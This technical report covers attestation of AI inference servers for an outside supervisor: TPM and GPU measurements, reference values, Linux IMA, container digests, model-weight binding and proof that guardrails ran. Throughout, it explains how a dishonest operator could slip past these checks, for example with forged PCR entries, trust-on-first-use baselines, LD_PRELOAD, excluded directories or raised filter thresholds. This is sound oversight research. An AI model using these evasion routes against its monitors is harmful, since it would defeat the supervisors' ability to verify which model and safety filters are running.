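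Traffic between nodes needs separate protection. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for confidential containers that leaves network connections between applications outside the protected boundary, so the applications have to encrypt them. A verifier can compare the firmware of NVIDIA's network cards with the company's manifests, but this does not show where the cards send data.

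### The cost in speed

An operator may resist GPU attestation if the protected mode makes the node much slower. In NVIDIA's own tests on a B300 system, output fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%. The tests ran Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, in a VM on an Intel TDX server, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Inputs were 1,024 or 8,192 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and outputs were 1,024 tokens.

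Schambach and colleagues, who do not work for NVIDIA, found a much higher overhead on older hardware. They ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on one H200, with inputs and outputs of 128 tokens. Compared with an ordinary VM and an unprotected GPU, they report an overhead in tokens per second of 35.0% to 62.8%, which tended to fall as the batch size rose from 1 to 64. The overhead in the delay before the first token fell from 38.3% to 11.2% as the inputs grew from 32 to 1,024 tokens.

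The two tests used different hardware, software, model sizes and request lengths, so they do not show that NVIDIA's figures are wrong. Both sources attribute much of the slowdown to the encrypted path between the CPU and the GPU. Each transfer and each new piece of work for the GPU adds a delay, which matters less when the GPU then computes for longer, so small models and short requests are slowed most. NVIDIA's test also used software with changes designed to reduce these delays. An operator who cites either figure for the example node should repeat the test with the node's own model and typical requests.

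Newer hardware may reduce the overhead. With a compatible CPU, Blackwell GPUs are designed to exchange encrypted data directly with the VM's memory, without a bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur presented this as a future option in August 2025, and Schambach and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that NVIDIA did not yet support it.

### Accelerators from other manufacturers

Schambach and colleagues name Graphcore's IPUs, processors designed for AI, as another accelerator with a built-in TEE, alongside NVIDIA's GPUs. The MITRE draft does not depend on NVIDIA's protocol, and its rule that one failure fails the node applies to any additional hardware TEE. For each type of accelerator, the operator should document how attestation works, whose root key the verifier must trust and which outside services it needs.

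If an accelerator cannot sign a report, the CPU's evidence can still show which driver and inference program the VM loaded. The supervisor then has to rely on the operator's claims about the accelerator's firmware.

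## How PCR values are matched against reference values

A verifier can download NVIDIA's signed manifests of expected measurements for a GPU, but no comparable source of PCR values covers a whole server. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 post by someone who worked on firmware transparency at Google, there has never been a public database of known-good TPM measurements. The example node's supervisor must therefore get the expected values elsewhere and decide how strictly to compare them with the node's PCR values.

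### The verifier's steps in order

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, set out the checks for routers and switches. A verifier can apply the same checks to a server:

1. The verifier follows the certificate chain of the attestation key (AK) to a manufacturer it trusts, or finds the AK in its record of earlier credential activations. If this fails, the key may belong to a laptop instead of a TPM, or the verifier may lack the manufacturer's root certificate.
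2. It checks the quote's signature with the AK. If this fails, someone has altered the quote or signed it with another key.
3. It checks the nonce and how long the answer took. A wrong nonce suggests an old quote. A late answer with the right nonce is stale, perhaps only because the network was slow.
4. It checks that the quote covers the PCRs it asked for, then hashes the PCR values that the node sent and compares the result with the signed digest. If the digests differ, the node sent values that the TPM did not sign.
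5. It replays the event log. If the result differs from the PCR values, the log is wrong or incomplete, but the PCR values are still the ones in the TPM.
6. It compares the PCR values or the log entries with the reference values. If they differ, the node loaded something that the verifier does not recognise.
7. It signs a verdict.

Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting a device that fails any of these checks, but the right response depends on which check failed. If the signature or nonce is bad, the supervisor has no evidence about the node's software. If only the comparison with the reference values fails, the supervisor has good evidence that the node loaded something unexpected.

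A programmer can easily leave out the check that the attestation key (AK) is trusted. The library documented in pkg.go.dev's *quote* (2026) checks the signature, nonce, PCR selection and digest, but the program that uses it must first establish trust in the AK.

A replay can fail for harmless reasons. Older Dasharo firmware fills only one PCR bank and writes dummy hashes in the log for the others, so a verifier has to skip the dummies. The log may also use a different hash function from the PCR bank in the quote. Intel's *Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) event logs* (2024) recommends enabling all the TPM's banks to avoid this, but that is safe only if the firmware fills every active bank, which older Dasharo releases do not. Intel's verification service returns an error if the replay fails for any PCR. The supervisor should also treat a failed replay as an error until someone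 has reproduced the fault on a similar machine, because an edited log produces the same mismatch.

A successful replay shows that the log is correct, but not that the node measured everything it should have. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) tested this by recording every command sent from a virtual machine to its software TPM and comparing the commands with the event log. On Linux systems running systemd versions released between 2020 and 2025, they found undocumented changes in what systemd measured. They also found inconsistent measurements of encrypted main disks, which made attestation ineffective for those systems. Their method needs an emulated TPM, so it can't check a node in service. But a supervisor could use it on a copy of the inference stack before approving reference values.

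Fedorkow and colleagues distinguish three verdicts on software: known good, known bad and unknown. The difference between known bad and unknown matters to a supervisor because an unknown hash could belong to a security update that nobody has registered yet.

The supervisor also depends on the verifier's code, which has to read files that a dishonest operator may have prepared. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues warn that verifiers often handle each platform with a plugin that has full access to the verifier, so a flaw in one plugin can compromise the results for every platform. Their alternative runs each platform's checking code in a sandbox and includes the code's hash in the signed result, so the supervisor can see which code checked the evidence.

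### Exact PCR values or rules for log entries

With exact matching, the verifier keeps a set $R_i$ of approved final values for each PCR it cares about. If $P_i$ is the node's value for register $i$, the node passes when

$$P_i \in R_i \quad \text{for every chosen register } i$$

Fedorkow and colleagues point out that the verifier doesn't need the event log to compare a PCR value with a known-good one, since the value depends on every measurement recorded in the register. The comparison fails if a measured component changes or the measurements occur in a different order.

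The alternative is to replay the log and apply rules to its entries. A rule might require that Secure Boot is on, or that every program measured into PCR 4 has a hash on the approved list. According to Unmitigated Risk, the attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft all base their checks on properties of the log.

The main reason to check log entries instead of comparing PCR values directly is that the reference values are easier to maintain. Unmitigated Risk describes a fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initial file systems. These allow $3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 3 = 72$ combinations on one server model and 360 on five models, each with its own set of PCR values. A verifier that checks log entries needs only $3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12$ approved hashes for one model. But it would also accept combinations that nobody had tested, such as the newest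 kernel on the oldest firmware.

Some PCRs vary even between identical machines. *Use Measured Boot*, from the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, gives the example of PCR 1, which includes the address of each machine's network card when machines boot over a network. Keylime can also match exact values in chosen PCRs, but its *User Selected PCR Monitoring* recommends using the event log for larger deployments.

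Rules for log entries can be strict or loose, depending on how they are written. Keylime's default rule, accept-all, accepts any software and checks at most that the log replays correctly. A stricter example in its documentation checks that the kernel command line contains "/grub". On its own, that check would still pass if the operator had added an option that turns off a security feature.

A rule can also fail if it looks at one entry in isolation. Intel publishes a sample rule that searches the log for an entry in PCR 7 showing that Secure Boot is on. Suppose the operator boots the example node with Secure Boot off. Software can still extend PCR 7 after the boot, so the operator extends it with the hash of a false entry showing Secure Boot as on and appends that entry to the log. The replay succeeds because the TPM did receive the hash. A verifier that only looks for one matching entry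 will find the false one.

To prevent this, the verifier must require the entry to come before the separator that ends the firmware's stage, and must reject a log with contradictory entries. Debian's *secureboot.go*, a file from an attestation library, returns an error if the structure of the log would allow tampering after the firmware has finished. Exact matching would also detect the false entry, because the extra measurement changes the final value of PCR 7.

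| | Exact PCR values | Rules for log entries |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Any change fails, even a harmless one | Depends on how strict the rules are |
| Upkeep | New values for each new combination | A new hash for each new component, and knowledge of each manufacturer's log format |
| What slips through | Changes in registers the verifier ignores, and old software whose values are still approved | Entries that no rule covers, untested combinations and false entries added later |

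A signed baseline reduces the upkeep of exact matching. The verifier accepts any set of PCR values signed with a trusted key, and the key holder signs a new set after each update. Unmitigated Risk recommends this for fleets whose security team controls the updates. In the example, the supervisor or an independent reviewer would have to hold the key, because the operator could otherwise sign the values of an unreviewed stack.

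The supervisor can also combine these methods. Exact matching suits an inference stack that the operator distributes as one fixed image. Rules are easier to use for firmware and drivers, which vary between server models.

### Where the reference values come from

The easiest way to get reference values is to boot the node, record its measurements and treat them as correct from then on. This is called trust on first use. Keylime has a tool that turns one node's boot log into a reference file, which an administrator can make stricter or more general. If the node was in a good state when first measured, the method detects later changes well.

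In the example, however, the operator controls the first boot. Suppose the operator installs an unreviewed kernel before the supervisor's first check. The verifier records that kernel's hash as the reference value, and the node passes every later check as long as the unreviewed kernel stays in place. If the operator replaces it with the approved kernel, the node fails. The check shows only that the node has stayed the same since the first check, which a dishonest operator can easily arrange.

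A supervisor who has to take reference values from a first boot can make them more reliable by choosing the installation image and being present when the node starts. To check the firmware, the supervisor could buy the same server model from another seller and compare the two servers' logs. This would reveal firmware that the operator had altered on the node, but not firmware that the manufacturer had altered on both servers.

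A manufacturer can also publish the expected values in a signed manifest. Fedorkow and colleagues require network device suppliers to do this, but their document is informational and not binding. Unmitigated Risk reports that most manufacturers don't publish such manifests, although the formats exist.

One of these formats is CoRIM, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which the IETF is developing. A CoRIM contains one or more smaller documents called CoMIDs, each listing the expected measurements for particular components. In an example on an IETF wiki, NVIDIA is the signer, and the manifest's identifier gives the product (a ConnectX-7 network card) and its firmware version.

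The way a manufacturer groups components in a manifest can affect how an operator installs updates. NVIDIA releases firmware for a server's management controller together with firmware for a programmable chip, and the CoRIM for that release covers both. An operator who updates only one may end up with a pair that has no valid reference, unless the other component's firmware did not change between the releases.

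Even a manufacturer that publishes manifests may cover only a few PCRs. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* says the company includes only PCR values that stay the same across machines and configurations. For its switch trays, NVIDIA (2025) lists reference values for PCRs 0 and 7, but none for PCRs 1 to 6. A verifier with only this manifest could confirm the trays' main firmware and Secure Boot policy, but not the bootloader hash in PCR 4.

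Fedorkow and colleagues also allow a device to supply its own manifest, which helps when the verifier has no internet connection. The manufacturer's signature prevents the operator from altering the manifest. But, as with GPU firmware, the operator could install an old version with a known flaw and send the manifest that matches it.

Google Cloud deals with the same risk on its own servers. Each server stores a signed policy that lists its expected hardware and measurements and has a unique revocation number. The verifier checks that number against its own copy of a revocation list, so it can reject an outdated policy without contacting another service.

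For software with public source code, a supervisor can calculate the reference values without relying on the operator's first boot or the vendor's list of hashes. This requires a reproducible build, one that produces an identical file whenever anyone runs it on the same source. The supervisor builds the image, hashes its parts in the order the node would load them, and repeats the extend calculations.

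Edgeless Systems lists PCRs 4, 9 and 11 as reproducible for its inference system, Continuum, meaning that someone can generate their values offline and compare them with the vTPM's. Together, these PCRs cover the kernel, initial file system and command line. The Secure Boot measurements in PCRs 7 and 14 and the measurements of Microsoft's firmware are not reproducible. Comparing the values ties the PCRs to an image, but the supervisor still needs a reproducible build to tie the image to its source code.

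A supervisor may need several sources of reference values for one node, such as a manifest for PCR 0, a rebuild for the kernel and a supervised first boot for the add-in cards' drivers. The sources may also conflict. Fedorkow and colleagues require the verifier to have a policy for such conflicts, but let the verifier's owner choose the policy.

### When nobody has audited the software

A rebuild shows which source code produced the software, but somebody still has to review that code. If the operator's inference stack contains a hidden way to switch off its safety filter and nobody has reviewed the code, a matching hash only confirms that the node is running that version.

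The Trusted Computing Group considers a case in which a government forces a cloud provider to install a compromised build. The build's hash would mean little to customers, so the group proposes one trusted audit that they can all rely on. It also suggests publishing the software that runs on the machines, with a transparency log, which is a public record that nobody can alter without detection. The log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspects the software, but it prevents an operator from secretly installing a special build.

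Unmitigated Risk proposes extending transparency logs to reference measurements. Google already keeps such a log for the factory software of its Pixel phones, but makers of server firmware had not adopted the practice by April 2026. Until they do, a supervisor could keep a smaller record of who reviewed the software behind each reference value and when. A hash without a review would still help the supervisor detect changes, but it shouldn't count as approval.

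### NVIDIA's Infra Controller

NVIDIA's Infra Controller, the source of the Dell boot log described earlier, relies on trust on first use. NVIDIA assumes that a machine is uncompromised when it first arrives, and turns its first measurements into reference values. The controller keeps four kinds of record:

- A report contains the PCR values that a machine has sent.
- A profile groups machines with the same manufacturer, product name and BIOS version (BIOS here means the motherboard's firmware). One example is Lenovo's ThinkSystem SR670 V2 with version U8E122J-1.51.
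- A bundle is a set of approved PCR values for a profile, which can have several bundles.
- A journal entry links a report to its profile and to any matching bundle, and records the result.

A new server goes through these steps:

1. It boots into the discovery system, where a program called scout contacts the controller and sends the certificate of the TPM's endorsement key.
2. The controller checks this certificate against the manufacturers' certificates that an administrator has installed. NVIDIA deliberately leaves the installation to a person, who has to confirm that they come from a reputable source.
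3. The controller sends a challenge, which scout solves with the TPM's help. Scout returns the solution with the PCR values.
4. The controller saves the report, finds or creates the machine's profile and looks for a matching bundle.
5. If a bundle matches, the machine's status becomes "Measured". The controller issues the certificates that scout needs for mutual TLS, a type of encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity.
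6. If no bundle matches, the controller checks whether an administrator has marked the machine or its profile for automatic approval. If so, it creates a new bundle from the report. Otherwise, attestation fails and the controller withholds the certificates.

Without those certificates, scout retries once a minute for up to ten years. Meanwhile, the machine stays in a "measuring" state and cannot become ready for customers.

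An administrator can resolve the failure by turning the report into a bundle or by approving the machine or profile, either once or permanently. The Attestations page in the controller's web interface lists the status of every machine, and administrators can open individual reports there and create bundles from them. A machine is in the "PendingBundle" state if it has sent measurements that match no bundle. For these machines, the page also shows the closest bundle if the controller has found one. An administrator can use it to see which registers changed, but can also approve the new values without finding out why they changed. Administrators can also export the approved values to another site, including any approved by mistake.

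Trust on first use is reasonable for NVIDIA's purpose. The controller's stated principles include "the machine is untrustworthy", and its tasks include making sure that a server is safe for the next customer. The data centre's operator sets up the server before any customer uses it, so the operator's first boot is a useful baseline for detecting what a customer changed.

An AI supervisor would be checking the operator, who controls the first boot, the controller and the approvals. The operator can also turn attestation off with one configuration setting. "Measured" on the Attestations page is therefore the operator's own judgment. To check it independently, the supervisor would need the signed evidence, and reference values from a source other than the operator.

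### The permissive rule on PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6

On a new site with attestation switched on, every machine fails attestation until an administrator approves some values. NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice includes a command that permanently approves all machines on the site, using PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6. NVIDIA describes this as accepting anything and advises caution.

The permanent approval is the main weakness. If a machine sends values that match no bundle, the controller creates a bundle from those values. A machine with altered firmware therefore adds its own measurements to the approved list. At its next check, it matches the new bundle and has the status "Measured", just like a machine whose values an administrator has reviewed.

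Even without automatic approval, the choice of registers would make the rule weak. On the Dell server, PCRs 3, 5 and 6 recorded only separators and a normal handover to the operating system, so an altered system that starts normally would produce the same values in all three.

Of the PCRs checked, only PCR 0 covers software that could differ, which is the motherboard's firmware. If an administrator approves the Dell server's values once and then ends automatic approval, the operator could replace the boot file scout.efi, the kernel inside it or the Secure Boot keys. The server would still pass, because those changes appear only in PCRs 4, 7 and 11.

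The TPM checks still apply under the permissive rule, so the controller can confirm that the response came from a known manufacturer's TPM. A supervisor who sees "Measured" should therefore check which registers the bundle covers and whether automatic approval is on.

### A kernel update that reaches part of a fleet

Suppose the operator has 40 nodes identical to the example node, all of which boot with GRUB. The approved kernel has hash $k_1$, and the supervisor has approved an update to a kernel with hash $k_2$. Operators often install updates in stages. The Infra Controller, for example, can limit each phase of a firmware update to a set portion of the racks. The fleet will therefore contain both kernels for a while, even if nothing has gone wrong.

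GRUB measures the files it reads into PCR 9. In simplified form, with $g$ for its configuration file and $i$ for the initial file system, the value before and after the update is

$$P_9 = H(H(H(0 \,\|\, g_1) \,\|\, k_1) \,\|\, i_1), \qquad P_9' = H(H(H(0 \,\|\, g_2) \,\|\, k_2) \,\|\, i_2)$$

PCR 8 also changes if GRUB's commands contain the new kernel's file name. Other registers may change too, depending on how the node boots:

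| Type of boot | PCRs that a kernel update can change | PCRs that it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| GRUB, with the kernel measured only as a file | 8 and 9 | 0 to 7 |
| GRUB, with the kernel also measured as a boot program | 4, 8 and 9 | 0 to 3 and 5 to 7 |
| Unified kernel image | 4 and 11, and sometimes 9 | 0 to 3 and 5 to 7 |

The kernel can appear in PCR 4 even with GRUB. For example, NVIDIA's operating system for InfiniBand switches measures the kernel there along with two bootloaders. PCR 7 stays the same if the new kernel is signed with the same key as the old one. A new kernel doesn't change PCR 0, so if PCR 0 changes during the update, the supervisor should ask about the firmware separately.

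The verifier should calculate $P_9'$ from the approved files before any node restarts. If it instead copies the value from the first updated node, it relies on trust on first use again, because the operator chose what that node loaded. The calculation also requires every node to receive the same initial file system. If each node builds its own during the update, $i_2$ may differ between nodes, and exact matching will reject nodes that have the right kernel.

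Two days into the update, the verifier checks all 40 nodes. It compares the kernel hashes in their logs, and the TPM's reset counter with its value before the update:

| Nodes | Kernel hash | Reset counter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | $k_2$ | Higher | The node has restarted with the approved update |
| 12 | $k_1$ | Unchanged | The node has not restarted yet |
| 1 | $k_1$ | Higher | The node has restarted with the old kernel |
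| 1 | $k_3$, not on any list | Higher | The node has loaded an unapproved or unregistered kernel |

The 12 lagging nodes may already have the new kernel on disk. Intel notes that the TPM's record of the kernel changes only when the system reboots, so these nodes will report $k_1$ until they restart. They need to restart by an agreed date, but the supervisor has no reason to suspect tampering.

The node that restarted with the old kernel may have done so before the operator installed the update, or the installation may have failed. If an earlier check showed $k_2$ on this node, someone or something has returned it to the old version. The verifier can detect this rollback only if it keeps past results, because $k_1$ is still an approved hash during the update.

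With exact matching, the node with $k_3$ fails because its PCR 9 value equals neither $P_9$ nor $P_9'$. The verifier's error may name only the register that failed, as with "measured_boot.invalid_pcr_0" in Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation*. The supervisor can see from the log whether only the kernel changed or the command line did too.

The supervisor can then ask the operator for the file whose hash is $k_3$. The operator can't substitute a harmless file, because its hash would be different. If the file turns out to be the manufacturer's emergency security fix, the supervisor can review it and add $k_3$ to the list. If the operator can't produce the file, the supervisor should treat the change as unapproved and take the node out of service.

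If $k_3$ appeared on 15 nodes instead of one, a mistake in the update would be a natural explanation. Google Cloud automatically stops an update when attestation failures rise, to keep such a mistake from spreading. But an operator can install an unapproved kernel on 15 nodes as easily as on one, so a supervisor who distrusts the operator should still ask for the file.

Once the update is complete, the verifier should remove $k_1$ from the approved list. If $k_2$ fixed a security flaw and $k_1$ stayed on the list, the operator could restart any node with the flawed kernel and still pass attestation.

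## Measuring the model and the software that runs after boot

Finding the approved kernel on every node shows what the nodes booted, but not which model they are serving. Suppose the example node boots the approved stack on Monday. On Tuesday, without restarting the node, the operator stops vLLM, replaces the weights with those of an unreviewed model, and starts a modified copy of vLLM. The firmware and bootloader have already finished their measurements, so PCRs 0 to 9 and the TPM's reset counter do not change, and the fresh quote that the supervisor requests on Wednesday passes verification.

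Most current practice checks a machine once, typically at boot, and would miss unauthorised code or kernel changes introduced later. Spina and colleagues call this the attestation gap. To close it, the chain of measurements has to continue after boot. The kernel has to measure programs, the program that starts containers has to measure their images, and the loader has to measure the model's weights.

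### How Linux IMA extends PCR 10

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is the part of the Linux kernel that measures files as the system uses them. It dates from 2004, according to *PDRIMA* (2025), a paper on run-time measurement for ARM processors. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which uses IMA to detect cheating in online games, describes how it works:

1. A program asks the kernel to run a file or to map a shared library into memory.
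2. IMA intercepts the request and hashes the file.
3. It adds an entry to its own log.
4. It extends PCR 10 with the measurement.

An example in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) shows that each log entry contains the PCR number, a hash of the entry, the file's hash and the file's name. The first entry, boot_aggregate, is a single hash over PCRs 0 to 7, which links the log to the preceding boot.

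The verifier replays this log against PCR 10 and looks up every file hash in a list of approved files. It can't compare PCR 10 with one expected value, because a running system starts many programs at once and their order varies from boot to boot. Imamura uses this method to establish the hash of a server-side script from the script's log entry, PCR 10 and a quote over that register.

IMA can also block a file from being opened if its hash differs from a stored good value. Like Secure Boot, this protects the node itself, but an outside supervisor still needs the signed measurements.

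Keylime can act on IMA's log. If a node loads a measured file that is not on the allowlist, Keylime puts the node into a failed state, according to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested this by running an unlisted script on a server. Keylime detected the violation in under one second, and after about three seconds the other servers had cut their encrypted connections to the machine. The test used an early version of Keylime and an attacker who made no effort to hide.

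### What IMA misses

vLLM is written largely in Python, which causes a problem straight away. If the operator passes a script to the Python interpreter as an argument, IMA has traditionally measured the interpreter, which is on the approved list, and not the script. Linux developers have since added a way for an interpreter to ask the kernel about a script before running it, and IMA can measure the script at that point, but each interpreter has to be changed to make the request. An administrator can instead tell IMA to measure every file that a program reads. The log then fills up with data files, and somebody has to maintain reference values for them.

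IMA hashes files, so it can't measure code that a program generates in memory. Inference software generates such code in normal operation, for example when it compiles code for a particular GPU, so a supervisor can't just forbid it. Spina and colleagues recommend supplementing IMA with behavioural monitoring for this software.

A program's behaviour also depends on more than its files. *Technical Report* (2019), which presents a toolkit for finding malicious code hidden in running programs, lists environment variables, communication between processes and the way programs link to libraries as areas that file hashes don't cover. *TPM-Attest* sets the environment variable LD_PRELOAD to make a game load an extra library before its usual ones. The library blocks network calls without changing the game. An operator could use the same variable to bypass a safety filter. IMA would record the extra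 library's hash, but if that library were already on the approved list for some other purpose, the node would pass.

To save time, IMA normally measures a file once and again only if the file changes, so a program can run again without a new log entry. This matters because verifiers often ignore some directories. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* describes a list of excluded paths whose hashes the verifier doesn't check. An operator could run an unapproved program from an excluded directory, and Keylime would ignore the resulting log entry. If the operator then moved the program to a checked directory on the same file system and ran it again, IMA would not log it again. Similarly, if the node ran a flawed program before an update, the operator can run the old copy after the update without adding to the log.

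*PRA-TLS* (2026) reports that Ruffin and colleagues found five weaknesses that let attackers evade checks based on Keylime and IMA. In their experiments, unexpected operating system updates also caused honest nodes to fail the checks. Generating the approved list automatically reduces these problems, but whoever controls the generator decides what is approved, so in the example the operator should not control it.

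IMA is part of the kernel, and *PDRIMA* points out that IMA's many extensions also depend on an uncompromised kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can stop IMA from recording anything more but cannot remove what is already in PCR 10. If IMA measured a malicious kernel module as it loaded, the module's hash stays on record, but an attack through a memory flaw may leave no entry.

Separate tools can check the kernel's memory for changes, for instance by hashing the table of functions that programs call. These checks can also miss changes, because Linux debugging features such as kprobes and ftrace can attach code to kernel functions and redirect them without altering that table or the list of loaded modules. Spina and colleagues advise implementers to list the active hooks and compare them with an expected set, and require those who don't to disclose the omission.

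### Adding container digests

A container image has a manifest that lists the hashes of its layers, so one SHA-256 digest of the manifest covers every file in the image, including Python scripts. This largely solves the problem of measuring interpreted code, provided the container cannot fetch or write new code after it starts. In the MITRE draft, the verifier compares the digest of each running image with an approved list at boot and when containers start or stop.

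A program on the node has to report which container images it started, and the verifier must be able to check that program too. On a TDX machine, the program can extend RTMR3 with an image's digest before starting the container. This works well for a node that starts the same few containers at every boot, but Yang and colleagues explain that it suits Kubernetes badly because Kubernetes constantly starts and stops pods, which are small groups of containers managed as units. The register would change each time, the log would grow without limit, and a verifier would need the complete history to interpret the register's value.

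The system measures the node's fixed management software separately from the pods, which change. During setup, it measures the management software into RTMR3. It then closes that register to further measurements and rejects any new pod that requests privileged access to the node. This change cannot be reversed, and it persists across reboots. The hash in the TDX quote's report data identifies the running pod. It covers the pod's specification, including its images, startup commands, storage and environment variables, so a verifier would detect an added LD_PRELOAD.

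A specification can name an image by digest or by a label such as "latest". The supervisor should require digests, because an operator can move a label to a different image without changing the specification's hash. The image digest also stays the same if someone opens a shell inside a running container and edits a program. Yang and colleagues' system blocks shell sessions by default, but a workload can opt in to them.

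They criticise Confidential Containers, an open-source project that gives each pod its own VM, for attesting the guest's operating system but not the content of the images. They propose a rival design, so a supervisor should check what the current version of Confidential Containers measures before relying on their criticism.

### Tying the weights to the node

Every earlier measurement can match its expected value even if the node serves the wrong model. Attesting a particular model requires measuring the model itself, which Sokolov describes as an engineering commitment that not every deployment makes.

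The approved loader can measure the weights directly by hashing them and extending a register with the result before vLLM may use them. The supervisor can compare that hash with the one from a safety test or from the model's publisher. But at one gigabyte per second, a 100-gigabyte file takes 100 seconds to hash, and the loader has to repeat the work at every start. Spina and colleagues consider the delay unacceptable for files of that size and propose treating weights as data, protected by authenticated encryption.

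Authenticated encryption produces a check value alongside the encrypted data. In simplified form, for a piece $W_i$ of the weights,

$$(C_i, t_i) = \mathrm{Enc}(k, W_i, a_i)$$

where $k$ is the key, $C_i$ the encrypted piece, $t_i$ the check value and $a_i$ a label that need not be secret, such as the model's version and the position of the piece. Decryption fails if anyone without the key has changed $C_i$, $t_i$ or $a_i$. A large model needs several pieces because AES-GCM, the most common method, can encrypt only about 64 gigabytes in one go. With the position in the label, an operator cannot swap two pieces unnoticed.

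The key goes only to a node that has passed attestation:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives $k$ to a key service.
2. The node creates a fresh key pair inside its TEE and puts a hash of the public key in the TEE report.
3. The key service checks the report's signature, nonce and measurements.
4. If they all pass, the service encrypts $k$ with the node's public key and sends it.
5. The loader recovers $k$ inside the TEE and decrypts the weights, stopping if any piece fails its check.

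If the operator forwards the service's reply to another machine, that machine cannot recover $k$ because it lacks the private key. In Yang and colleagues' system, the key service runs in its own TEE, and the service and the node's software attest to each other before transferring any key.

An owner who wants to keep the weights secret will store them encrypted, so the node must decrypt them at each start. Checking integrity during decryption avoids a separate hash calculation over the whole file, which is an advantage when the file is above 100 gigabytes.

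Spina and colleagues call the resulting assurance equivalent to hashing, but that is true only if the operator does not hold the key $k$. A successful decryption shows that somebody with $k$ encrypted these weights. An operator with $k$ could therefore encrypt an unreviewed model, and it would decrypt without an error. The supervisor needs either an independent party to hold the key or a digest of the weights in the evidence. The MITRE draft recommends recording such a digest.

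Releasing the key also does not ensure that the node uses the model. Unless the measured loader rejects all other weights, the operator could fetch $k$, ignore it and load an unencrypted file. If a node later fails a check, the key service can refuse its next request but cannot remove $k$ from the node's memory.

A hash tree is another option for weights that are not secret. Yang and colleagues use one to protect the operating system's disk. The node measures only the top hash at boot, and the kernel checks each block against the tree when reading it. The same technique would work for a read-only disk of weights.

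| Method | What identifies the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | The hash in a register | Slow for large files |
| Authenticated encryption | The key, or a recorded digest | A key holder can encrypt a different model |
| Hash tree | The top hash, measured at boot | The weights must stay on a read-only disk |

Before serving a model, operators often compress it by storing its weights at lower precision. This step, called quantisation, changes the model's hash. *Attestable Audits* handles this by running the compression inside a TEE, which then publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version. The statement shows that the smaller model was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

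### Guardrail configuration files

A guardrail is a check around a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Its settings can matter as much as its code. An operator who raises a filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 may effectively disable it, even though every program on the node still has its approved hash.

Spina and colleagues call for IMA to hash system prompts, filter rules and safety policies when the software loads them. IMA's policy needs a rule for this because programs read these files but don't run them. If a developer writes the filter rules into the source code instead, the container's digest covers them, but any other change to the program also changes that digest. The draft recommends separate files so that a verifier can see when the filter rules specifically have changed. It also calls for a signed list of the outside sources, such as document collections, from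 which the model may retrieve information.

Prompts and scoring rules raise the same issue when an AI system judges people. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a signed record for each grant application that covers the model, scoring rubric, prompt template, input and output. Before an application enters the TEE, the agency removes any hidden instructions to the model, so the record includes hashes of the application from before and after this cleaning. An auditor with the original file could repeat the cleaning and compare the result. The design is still a proposal, and the paper claims only that it can show that the approved model and rubric processed the recorded input, not that the score was fair.

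A matching hash for a filter's settings shows that the node loaded them. Determining whether the filter then checked a particular answer requires evidence tied to that answer.

### Sokolov's test of binding an answer to a platform

Sokolov's experiment used an emulated TPM to link a record of an AI agent's actions to the state of the machine that produced the record. The emulator, swtpm, ran on one developer workstation. A simulated boot extended PCRs 0 to 3, with a stand-in for the model in PCR 3. Sokolov then combined a hash of the agent's recorded outcome with a fresh nonce and placed the result in the quote's qualifying data, so one signature covered the outcome, the nonce and the PCRs.

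He proposes three verdicts on the platform. "Attested" means that the evidence matches the reference values. "Contested" means that the evidence is there but contradicts them. "Expired" means that it is too old, or that something it depends on, such as a signing key, has lapsed. All four test cases came out as designed:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct PCRs and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different digest extended into PCR 3, as if the operator had swapped the model | Contested |
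| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected before any verdict |

Separate terms describe whether someone had permitted the agent's action: authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. Sokolov considers "authorised, contested" the most interesting combination because the agent's own record looks clean, but the measurements show a different platform from the one the operator claims. The experiment varied only the platform verdict and used an invented record that was always authorised.

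The results support the protocol but give no guarantee about hardware. The emulator is an ordinary program, so whoever controls the workstation could read its keys and sign an "Attested" quote for any model. A physical TPM would protect the keys, but it would still sign whatever hashes it received. The test also never hashed an actual model. A real deployment needs an approved loader that hashes the weights it loads. It also needs a register that the server's firmware does not already use, which rules out PCR 3.

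The quote also cannot show by itself that the model produced the answer, because the software that requests the quote chooses the qualifying data. An auditor could not always settle the matter by running the model again, because language models usually pick words partly at random and a second run may give a different answer. Sokolov notes that reproducing the first answer would require a record of the sampling settings and the random generator's state, as well as a fixed set-up for the arithmetic, since parallel processors can round the same sum differently.

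### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* starts from the requirement that Sokolov's test leaves open, that known software must create the link. A public wrapper program contains an open-source guardrail and handles everything that goes into and out of the developer's private agent. The TEE measures the wrapper when it starts, and the agent loads afterwards. For a question $x$ and an answer $r$, the wrapper asks the TEE to sign

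$$(m,\; d), \qquad d = H(x, r)$$

where $m$ is the wrapper's measurement. A user computes both values independently and compares them. If they match, the approved wrapper handled that question and answer, and its public code sends every answer through the guardrail.

The researchers built this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer in another 100, and verification failed every time. These tests cover the basic forms of tampering but not attacks on the enclave.

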